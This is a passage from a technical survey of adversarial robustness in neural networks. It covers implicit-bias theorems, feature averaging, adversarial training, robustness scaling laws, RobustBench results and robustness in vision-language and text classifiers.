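changes the prediction on every training example when the attacker subtracts it from the positive ones and adds it to the negative ones. Its length is at most a constant times √(d/m). This holds for every network that satisfies the KKT conditions, whatever its width. A robust network for the same data exists as long as the hidden layer has at least m neurons, and changing its predictions takes a perturbation of order √d.

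The proof uses a consequence of the KKT conditions: every neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs. A neuron with a positive output weight adds positive examples and subtracts negative ones, and a neuron with a negative output weight does the reverse. For a positive example x, the argument runs as follows:

1. The score of x is exactly 1, because under these assumptions no training example has a score above the required minimum.
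2. Subtracting z doesn't increase the output of any neuron with a positive output weight, since the training inputs are nearly orthogonal.
3. Subtracting z raises the input to the neurons with negative output weights. Some may start below zero, but the KKT conditions limit how far. The first part of the perturbation brings them up to zero, and the rest increases their combined output by at least 2.

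The score therefore falls to −1 or lower. Since z depends only on the training data, it fools every network that gradient flow could reach from that data. This offers one explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which the theorems on random weights could not explain.

With d = 10,000, the limit on m means the theorem covers only about a dozen random training examples, because two random inputs of length √d have an inner product of about √d in size. Vardi and colleagues therefore trained networks on up to d^1.5 random inputs, with d between 100 and 1,000. At least 92% of the examples had scores close to the smallest in the training set, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the predictions on all of these. The results were almost the same for widths from 100 to 8,000 neurons.

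But the labels in these experiments were random, so there was nothing to learn beyond the training set. The robust network in the theorem also can't classify new data of this kind, because each of its neurons responds only near one training example and a new random input gets a score of 0.

### Accurate on new data and still fragile

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to fresh inputs. Their data form k equally common clusters. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, every cluster belongs to one of two classes, and an input is a centre plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. They proved three things, which hold with high probability when d is large:

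- Any network that satisfies the KKT conditions classifies nearly all fresh inputs correctly, given about k·(ln d)² training examples. That is little more than it takes to see every cluster once.
- If both classes contain a fixed share of the clusters, a single perturbation with a length of order √(d/k) changes the prediction on nearly all fresh inputs.
- Another network with one hidden layer is just as accurate, and changing its predictions takes a perturbation of order √d.

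For inputs of dimension d = 10,000 and k = 25 clusters, ignoring constants, a change of size 20 can fool the trained network, although a network that withstands changes of up to size 100 is possible. These values satisfy the theorem's assumptions if the cluster centres are orthogonal and σ = 0.01, and about 2,100 training examples are then enough. If σ = 1, the assumptions fail at d = 10,000 for any number of clusters.

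The factor of √k is easiest to explain with a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of all the cluster centres, each multiplied by its class (±1) and divided by d. At the centre of a positive cluster, its score is 1. Its weight vector has length √(k/d), or 0.05 in the example, so the boundary is 1/0.05 = 20 away. To reach it, an attacker subtracts 4% of every positive centre and adds 4% of every negative one. The change along the input's own cluster centre lowers the score by only 0.04, and the changes along the other 24 lower it by 0.96. The robust network avoids this because only one of its neurons is active near any input. Frei and colleagues show that a trained ReLU network also responds to the directions of all k clusters at once, even though it isn't linear.

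If the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is also accurate on fresh inputs, and it is more robust than the trained network because an attacker needs a perturbation of order √d to fool it. Adding neurons doesn't make the trained network more robust, since the theorem holds at any width. Having enough parameters, as the law of robustness requires, therefore does not guarantee robustness.

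### Feature averaging

The KKT conditions describe the limit of infinitely long training and don't specify which network it reaches. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, followed gradient descent for a finite number of steps. They used exactly orthogonal centres, fixed the output weights, and started the trainable weights close to zero. They proved that every neuron ends up pointing along the average of all the cluster centres with the same sign as its output weight, which they call feature averaging. The network then behaves as if it had only two neurons, whatever its actual size, and a perturbation of order √(d/k) against all the centres flips nearly every prediction.

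The proof needs d to be at least of order k¹⁰ and the number of training examples to be at least of order k⁷. For k = 25, these powers are about 100 trillion and 6 billion, so the figures of 20 and 100 only illustrate the scaling. Li and colleagues say they chose these conditions to simplify the calculations and that weaker ones may be enough.

#### Finer labels

Two-class labels don't require a network to distinguish clusters of the same class. Li and colleagues therefore also analysed a network trained to identify the cluster itself. They obtained a two-class prediction by subtracting its total probability for the negative clusters from its total for the positive ones. Each neuron then aligns with a single cluster centre, and the classifier withstands perturbations of order √d. The finer labels don't guarantee this robustness, because some networks identify every cluster almost perfectly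 and are still fragile to perturbations of order √(d/k). With cluster labels, however, the implicit bias of gradient descent leads to a robust solution.

They checked this on CIFAR-10 by merging its ten classes into two groups of five. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its final layer with a small two-layer network, and trained only the new layers. With two labels, the weights for each group were about equally aligned with the average feature vectors of its five classes. With ten labels, each set of weights aligned mainly with one class. The comparison may exaggerate the averaging, because they divided the two-label network's neurons evenly among the classes and averaged the weights in each set, which would blur any specialisation.

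A separate test used whole ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on digits and CIFAR-10. On the two-group task, networks trained with ten labels kept higher accuracy under ℓ2 PGD attacks than networks trained with two. This supports the theory, but finer labels are clearly not a full remedy, since ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already learn from ten labels and are still fragile. Each class might contain clusters of its own that the network averages, but the experiments don't test this.

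### An activation function that changes the outcome

*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) keeps the clustered data but changes the neurons. Its polynomial ReLU raises a neuron's ReLU output to a power p and divides the result by ‖w‖^(p−1), where w is the neuron's weight vector. For an input of length 1, this multiplies the ReLU output by cos^(p−1) θ, where θ is the angle between the input and w. With p = 3, a neuron at 60° to the input gives a quarter of its ReLU output.

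The power p also affects how neurons turn early in training, when all the weights are small. If a neuron has a positive output weight, each training example that activates it pulls the neuron closer if the example is positive and pushes it away if the example is negative. In an ordinary ReLU network, these forces are equally strong, so the neuron turns towards the average of the positive clusters. With p = 3, the force is proportional to the squared cosine. If a neuron has cosines of 0.6 and 0.3 with two positive centres, the first pulls four times as hard, and its advantage grows as the neuron turns towards it, so the neuron is more likely to align with a single cluster.

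Min and Vidal calculated the radius at which attacks begin to succeed against the two classifiers that training should produce. With the data scaled so that the centres have length √d, this radius is √(d/k) for the averaging classifier and √(d/2) for the one that cubes its outputs. In the running example, these are 20 and 71. No classifier can do much better than 71, because two centres are 141 apart and an attacker can move an input to the midpoint, about 71 from each.

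The table shows the example with 13 positive and 12 negative clusters and no noise. The attack, as above, shifts the input by 4% of every centre and has length 20. Every classifier starts with a score of 1 at the centre of a positive cluster.

| Hidden neurons | Score after the attack | Shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| One per class, along the average centre | 0 | 20 |
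| One per cluster, no threshold | 0.48 | 28 |
| One per cluster, with a threshold | 0.92 | 50 |
| One per cluster, output cubed | 0.88 | 71 |

To resist attack, the network has to suppress small contributions as well as separate the clusters. Without thresholds, the twelve negative neurons still contribute 0.04 each, and the network is only slightly harder to attack than the averaging classifier. A threshold removes these contributions, and cubing reduces each from 0.04 to 0.000064. Converting scores to probabilities has a similar effect in the network trained on cluster labels.

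In the 2024 paper, Min and Vidal proved robustness for the constructed classifier but only conjectured that gradient flow finds it. They supported the conjecture with a theorem on the early phase of training and simulations using ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) report in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* that Min and Vidal have since proved that gradient flow learns robust classifiers with polynomial ReLUs on clustered data.

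Min and Vidal also trained networks to tell odd digits from even digits. Larger values of p made the networks more robust to ℓ∞ attacks and slightly more accurate on unaltered images. But the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement. Min and Vidal suggest the improvement comes from activations that vary in more directions.

### What adversarial training changes

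Allen-Zhu and Li (2022) proposed that ordinary training leaves small traces of many patterns in each neuron's weights, besides its main one. Each trace is harmless on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can activate many of them together. Adversarial training changes the training examples but not the architecture, and they argue that it works by removing these traces, which they call feature purification.

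*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) analyses a data model in which images contain both robust and fragile patterns. A few patches of each image contain a strong pattern for the class, such as a cat's ear, and many contain a weak one, such as a faint texture. Either pattern alone is enough to classify unaltered images, so both a robust and a fragile solution exist. The learner is a small convolutional network whose activation function is cubic near zero.

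Early in ordinary training, the weight on each pattern grows at a rate proportional to its square times the sum of that pattern's cubed strengths over all patches. In one simulation, one patch had a robust pattern of strength 2 and fifteen patches each had a fragile pattern of strength 1. The sums are 2³ = 8 for the robust pattern and 15 × 1³ = 15 for the fragile one, so the fragile pattern's weight grows faster if both weights start out equal. Under this approximation, the robust weight has only about doubled by the time the fragile weight reaches infinity. In actual training, growth slows once the network classifies the training images correctly, and the robust weight never catches up.

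The outcome depends on the balance between robust and fragile patterns. A robust pattern of strength 3, for example, would outweigh the fragile ones by 27 to 15. Li and Li assume there are enough fragile patterns to outweigh the robust ones even after cubing, so a cubic activation doesn't protect the network in their model.

Under adversarial training, the network also learns the fragile pattern first, because the attack in the analysis takes one step proportional to the gradient and is weak while the weights are small. As the weights grow, the attack gets stronger until it cancels the fragile pattern in every training image, and the weight on that pattern stops growing. With a radius of 1.2, the attack can reduce the robust pattern only from 2 to 0.8, so the weight on it keeps growing and eventually dominates. In the simulation, robust accuracy stayed at zero until about epoch 150 and then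 rose. Standard ℓ∞ PGD takes full-sized steps even when the gradient is small, so it might make this first phase much shorter.

Li and Li looked for the same effect in real images, using the method of Ilyas and co-authors to build versions of three datasets that emphasise either robust or fragile patterns. Ordinary training mainly increased accuracy on the fragile versions, while adversarial training increased accuracy on the robust versions and limited it on the fragile ones. The theorem also predicts almost perfect robust accuracy on new data, but real adversarially trained networks fall far short of that on CIFAR-10. The model may describe which patterns such networks learn to rely on, but it leaves out whatever causes robust overfitting.

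### How slowly training approaches its limit

Even when the implicit bias favours a robust solution, gradient descent may take an extremely long time to reach it. Smorodinsky and colleagues studied about the smallest nonlinear case, a network with two ReLU neurons and a single number as input, trained on one point labelled negative at −1 and one labelled positive at +1. The best decision boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both points. Once the loss is below 0.5, gradient flow converges to this boundary, and so does gradient descent with a small fixed step size. But for almost every starting point, the margin under gradient descent falls short of 1 by an amount that shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps.

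Once each neuron responds to only one of the two points, the boundary lies at

(b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights, and the denominator grows only logarithmically. If the weights start at 2.8 and −0.4, with zero biases and a step size of 0.05, the boundary begins at exactly 0 and the margin is perfect. Training then moves the boundary away from 0, and the margin falls to about 0.81 after some 600 steps. It recovers to 0.90 after a million steps and 0.95 after a trillion, and would need about 10⁵³ steps to reach 0.99.

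After a million steps in this example, the delay has reduced the margin by only a tenth, far less than the factor of √k lost to averaging. The delay matters more when interpreting theorems based on the KKT conditions, because they describe a limit that real training may never get near. The finite-time result on feature averaging doesn't depend on reaching that limit. Smorodinsky and colleagues expect larger networks to converge at least as slowly, but they haven't proved it. For linear classifiers, dividing the step size by the training loss gives a faster convergence rate of 1/t. It is not known whether this would preserve the implicit bias in a nonlinear network, and the larger steps could also switch off ReLU neurons permanently.

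## How well do the theories describe networks in use?

The theorems on gradient flow describe small networks trained for a very long time on well-separated clusters. The other theories also make simplifying assumptions. The table compares the theories' assumptions with the conditions in networks that people use.

| Theory | Data | Architecture | Training | Perturbation | Networks in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
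| Near-linearity theorems | One fixed input | Random weights, mostly fixed depth | None | ℓ2, about ‖x‖/√d | Weights that depend on the data |
| Feature-space margin | Any | Finite Lipschitz constant | Any | Usually ℓ2 | Loose bounds on the constant, or no finite constant |
| Superposition | Synthetic concepts | Small, with a narrow layer | Ordinary | ℓ2 | Many nonlinear layers and unknown concepts |
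| Isoperimetry | Strongly concentrated | Any | Any that leaves some errors | Mostly ℓ2 | Photographs, which vary far more in some directions than in others |
| Fragile patterns | Many weak signals, one strong one | Any | Any | ℓ∞ | Patterns of unknown number and strength |
| Too few examples | Two normally distributed classes | Any | Any | ℓ∞ | Up to hundreds of millions of generated images |
| Robust-risk bounds | Independent draws from one distribution | Often fully connected, with limited weights | Any | Any norm, often ℓ2 | Convolution or attention, with weights too large for a useful bound |
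| Law of robustness | Isoperimetric, with noisy labels | Limited parameter size | Fits the labels below the noise level | None; bounds the Lipschitz constant | Training that stops early or rarely repeats an image |
| Implicit bias | Nearly orthogonal clusters | One hidden layer | Gradient flow, usually to its limit | ℓ2 | Deep networks and a limited number of steps |

Almost none of these theorems cover adversarial training on a huge number of generated images, the method that produces the most robust CIFAR-10 networks. The mechanism a theorem describes may still operate in settings the theorem doesn't cover, but only measurements can show whether it does.

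### How robust are the best networks now?

RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared its 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. These are the leaders in each category:

| Dataset | Perturbation radius | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
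| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

For comparison, Salvatore and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that was 94.8% accurate on unaltered images and 0% accurate under AutoAttack.

The last column overstates how much accuracy robust networks lose, because the best ordinary networks also have better architectures. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or similar architecture, robust networks are on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. At the ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the leading robust network is slightly more accurate than its ordinary counterpart (95.3%), although the counterpart has a different depth and width. The conflict between accuracy and robustness that Tsipras and co-authors proved for their model is therefore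 small in at least one real setting.

All four leaders use a modification from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). The method takes a network that has finished adversarial training, measures the mean and standard deviation of each channel before every activation function, and replaces any value close enough to its channel's mean with that mean. This raised robust accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.6% to 62.1% on ImageNet without retraining, and barely changed accuracy on unaltered images. The method resembles the thresholds in the clustered-data example, which removed the small contributions that an attacker adds up.

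The modification also makes the network flat near each mean, so no gradient passes through there. Amini and colleagues say they add it only after training for this reason. The lack of gradient could also hamper gradient-based attacks, and part of the gain would then come from weaker attacks. AutoAttack includes one search that needs no gradients, but an attack designed for this modification would be a stronger test.

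On ImageNet, larger networks tend to be more robust. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four networks trained at 4/255. Robust accuracy rises from 42.2% for a ResNet-101 with 44.5 million parameters to 62.3% for Swin-L, a transformer with 196.5 million. The networks also differ in architecture and training schedule, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to size. The figures come from 1,000 images, so chance alone can shift a result by about three points.

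### What do the scaling curves predict?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied size and data separately. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss under attack with the formula

L = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images. B and E depend on the quality of the generator, which they measured with FID, a score that is 0 when generated and real images have the same statistics. Their best generator scored 1.65.

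They also fitted a straight line that converts loss into accuracy under PGD, which tends to be about a point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack. Putting their constants into both formulas gives these predictions:

| Case | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Remaining loss E | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 366 million parameters, 500 million images | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.561 | 73.7% |
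| Ten times as many of both | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.561 | 77.8% |
| Original size, perfect generator | 0.059 | 0.099 | 0.480 | 78.0% |
| No limit on size or data, current generator | 0 | 0 | 0.561 | 83.7% |
| No limit on size or data, perfect generator | 0 | 0 | 0.480 | 89.8% |

The first row describes Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network, which reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, about a point better than predicted. Its training data included one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones, which may have helped. The network in the second row would score about four points higher but take a hundred times the computation. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with a perfect image generator, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

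The ceiling of about 90% is a long extrapolation, and it depends on which formula is used. A second formula in the same paper gives E = 0.52 for a perfect generator, which would lower the ceiling to about 87%.

Nobody has yet tested the curve with a much larger network on RobustBench, and the newest RobustBench entry in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024. The current CIFAR-10 leader is the 366-million-parameter network with the MeanSparse modification, which added 1.6 points. According to the fitted formula, achieving the same gain through scale would have taken about four times the computation. The curve therefore describes one architecture and training method, and changes to the network can move results above it.

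*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models on random perturbations, masks, corruptions and changes of style, which it calls attacks. It reports that ten times as much data reduced the attacks' success rate by 3.2% on average, while a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by 13.4%. In the CIFAR-10 fit, by contrast, data and size matter about equally. The 36-model study is weak evidence about robust risk, however, because none of its attacks looks for the worst perturbation within a small radius.

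### Do the remaining errors fool people too?

Bartoldson and colleagues also examined the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the altered images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four were right, or if one person was right and confident. The other 727 images were invalid, making up 28% of the errors and 7% of the test set. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

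The people were about 25 points more accurate on the unaltered versions of these images, so poor image quality explains only part of their errors. The attack made some images ambiguous or turned them into pictures of something else. Suggala and co-authors left open whether CIFAR-10 meets their margin condition at 8/255. These results suggest that the condition fails for a few percent of the images, even though CIFAR-10 images of different classes are much further apart than 2ε.

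People's average accuracy on the full set is 90.5%, assuming they would also correctly classify every altered image that the network did. This is close to the projected ceiling of 89.8%, and Bartoldson and colleagues treat the agreement as support for both numbers. The support is weak because the three people tested came from the research team, the attack targeted the network rather than them, and attacks on a better network would produce different images. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5% and the human estimate is 96.5%, so most of the gap between the network and people remains.

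### Which theories fit the curves?

The gains from data fit the theories in which robust learning needs more examples. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million parameters and more images reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, while an older one with 267 million parameters reached 70.7%. But the gains don't follow the same curve as in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and co-authors, where a handful of examples removes nearly all of the robust risk. On CIFAR-10, ten times as many images remove only 41% of the loss caused by limited data.

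The networks used in the fit trained on almost every generated image only once, so more images also meant more training steps. The study therefore can't separate the effect of having too few examples from the effect of training too briefly.

Because the network trains on each image only once, it has little chance to memorise examples. Robust overfitting of the kind that Rice and co-authors found is therefore unlikely to explain most of the remaining errors. The shift from generated to real images may explain some of them, which would fit the large effect of generator quality.

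The same fact makes the curves a poor test of the law of robustness, which applies only to networks that fit noisy training labels. One smooth formula describes networks both smaller and larger than 154 million parameters, the size the law suggests if every pixel value counts as a dimension.

The remaining loss E, which more data and parameters can't remove, could come from ambiguous images, a conflict between accuracy and robustness, or an architecture or training method that misses the best classifier. Concentration alone is unlikely to explain it, since the best estimate of its limit is above every ceiling in the table. The curves contain no measurements of feature vectors or weights, so they can't distinguish between crowded class directions, stretched distances and the bias of gradient descent.

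### What changes in vision-language models?

Many current systems use an encoder to turn an image into vectors for a language model. The encoder is often CLIP, which learns from captions instead of class labels. Training on captions doesn't remove the vulnerability. Salvatore and colleagues found that the small images CLIP matches strongly to "a photo of a cat" spread over about 2,650 of 3,072 dimensions.

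Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, studied LLaVA, which combines such an encoder with a language model of 7 billion parameters. The attacker changes pixel values by up to 8/255 to make the correct answer less likely. Earlier defences made the encoder more robust but kept its output close to CLIP's so that it would fit into an existing system. Malik and colleagues dropped this constraint and trained the rest of the system around encoders that others had adversarially trained on a very large collection of captioned images. Under strong attacks, the average caption score (CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions) rose by 28 points, and accuracy on questions about images rose by 11.7%.

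Robust ImageNet classifiers were less useful as encoders. To predict which encoders would work, Malik and colleagues fitted a linear map from each encoder's output to CLIP's, then tested the mapped encoders under attack in new classification tasks. Encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet did clearly worse than those that had also learned from captions. Making a network robust on a fixed set of classes evidently doesn't guarantee that it will be robust in other tasks.

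Adversarial training made a system with an ordinary CLIP encoder perform worse, both with and without attacks. The margin inequality may explain why. If the encoder turns a tiny change in the image into a large change in its output, the later layers have to give the same answer over a large region of outputs, which may include those of quite different images. Training only the later layers can't separate those images. With a robust encoder, adversarial training raised the system's caption score by 1.9 points and its accuracy on questions by 4.3%.

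### Why is text different?

Text has no natural norm under which small changes always preserve meaning. A pixel value can change by 1/255, but words are discrete and can't change by a small fraction. The number of changed words doesn't measure the change in meaning either. Adding "not" to "The loan was approved" reverses its meaning, while "The bank agreed to lend the money" keeps most of the meaning and changes almost every word.

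Language models turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, its embedding. Norms, gradients and Lipschitz constants are defined for embeddings, so the margin inequality applies to them directly. A guarantee for every embedding within some radius also covers every text whose embeddings lie within it. But most points in that region don't correspond to any text, so a perturbation of the embeddings that changes the prediction may not correspond to any text either.

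#### A margin bound for paraphrases

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) uses two embedding models to define a small change in text. A reference model measures whether a paraphrase has kept its meaning, and the paraphrase may move the reference embedding by at most η. The classifier under attack has its own representation of the text, followed by a linear final layer with two classes. The paper examines how far this representation can move while the reference embedding stays within η of its original position.

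They treat small rewordings as continuous and approximate both models as linear near the original text. For a rewording in direction u, the squared movement is uᵀAu in the classifier and uᵀBu in the reference model, where A and B come from the derivatives of the two models. The attackability index is the largest ratio of the two:

λ\* = max over u of (uᵀAu)/(uᵀBu).

The classifier's representation can then move by at most η√λ\*. If the feature-space margin is larger than this and the linear approximation holds, no paraphrase within the limit changes the prediction. This is the margin inequality again, with √λ\* as a local stretching factor.

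Suppose a text can change in two independent ways. Changing the word order moves the reference embedding by 1 and the classifier's representation by 2, while changing the vocabulary moves them by 0.1 and 0.5 respectively. The stretching factors are 2 and 5, so λ\* is 5² = 25. With η = 0.1, the representation can move by up to 0.5, which is more than a margin of 0.4. But if only changes in word order move the representation towards the decision boundary, it can move just 0.2 in that direction, and the prediction is safe.

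Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore divide each text's margin by the stretching factor towards the boundary, which gives 0.4/2 = 0.2 here. An attacker can flip the predictions for the share of texts where this number is below η. This share includes every changed prediction, even those that change from wrong to right, so it differs from robust risk.

For a finished classifier, a standard inequality bounds the error in estimating this share from a sample. With 5,000 texts, the estimate is within 2.3 percentage points of the true share for all values of η at once, with 99% probability. This is far tighter than the robust-risk bounds for deep networks, because it doesn't have to cover every network that training might have produced. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove a margin bound for a final layer chosen using the training data. It subtracts a penalty for the text's local sensitivity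 from the ordinary margin, much as the bound for linear classifiers subtracts ε‖w‖\*. The bound treats the embedding models as fixed, so it doesn't cover their training.

All of this depends on the reference model. If an input change affects the classifier but not the reference model, λ\* is infinite. If the reference model doesn't respond to an added "not", the theory counts a reversal of meaning as a paraphrase. Paraphrases are also discrete sentences rather than points on a continuum. As with images, failing to find an adversarial example doesn't prove that none exists, unless the candidates cover the neighbourhood densely enough.

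#### Model size

Measurements on language classifiers suggest that model size helps, but not by itself. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) examines spam classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models that vary in size. It measures how much computation adversarial training needs to limit a gradient-guided token search to a 10% success rate while keeping accuracy on unaltered messages within two points of its starting value. Larger models needed less computation to reach this target, relative to the amount used in their original training.

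Adversarial training can take more compute even when its share of the original training compute falls. If the original training takes ten times as much compute and the share halves, adversarial training takes five times as much. The largest model went through only 5 rounds of adversarial training, compared with 60 for the smallest, so its result is probably less precise. When the training used a weaker attack that picks tokens at random, no model reached the target. This matches the early digit experiments, in which training on random noise barely helped.

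### What do the measurements miss?

Weak attacks can inflate robust accuracy in vision-language models too. Malik and colleagues found that randomly changing the image before it enters the system raised an ordinary model's performance under attack from near zero to the level of robust models. The attacker in that test knew the model but not the random changes. An attacker who knew about them could average over many random versions while searching for an adversarial image, so the result isn't evidence of a larger input-space margin.

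Some researchers study the path an attack takes for signs that a network or its evaluation is unreliable. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded the steps of PGD on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies had similar average loss and similarly stable gradient directions, but the number of steps before the prediction changed distinguished them better. A smooth path therefore doesn't show that a network is robust. Automatic checks can still catch many unreliable evaluations. One in *Auto-ART* (2026) detected 11 of 12 known cases in which a defence hid its gradients, though with so few cases the true detection rate could be anywhere from 64% to 100%.

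Results for one norm also transfer poorly to another. A proof of robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 covers every perturbation with an ℓ2 length of up to 8/255, or 0.031, because no single value can change by more than the total length. The usual ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, sixteen times as large, so the proof does not guarantee robustness at that radius. In practice, when *Auto-ART* took the worst result over several norms, accuracy was 23.5 points lower on average across ten networks. Such proofs also do not cover rotated or blurred images whose pixels change by more than the radius.

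Reznik and colleagues compared robust networks with people instead of using norms. They used an image generator to search for pictures that two robust ImageNet networks confidently place in different classes, then asked 60 participants to choose between the two classes. Each network agreed with the participants about half the time. Because the two networks always disagree on these pictures, exactly one of them matches any given answer, so their average agreement has to be 50%. The result shows only that none of the four networks was closer to human judgement than the others.

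The better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were chosen to be difficult for robust networks, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs. Reznik and colleagues conclude that robustness within a small radius and agreement with people are different properties and need separate tests.
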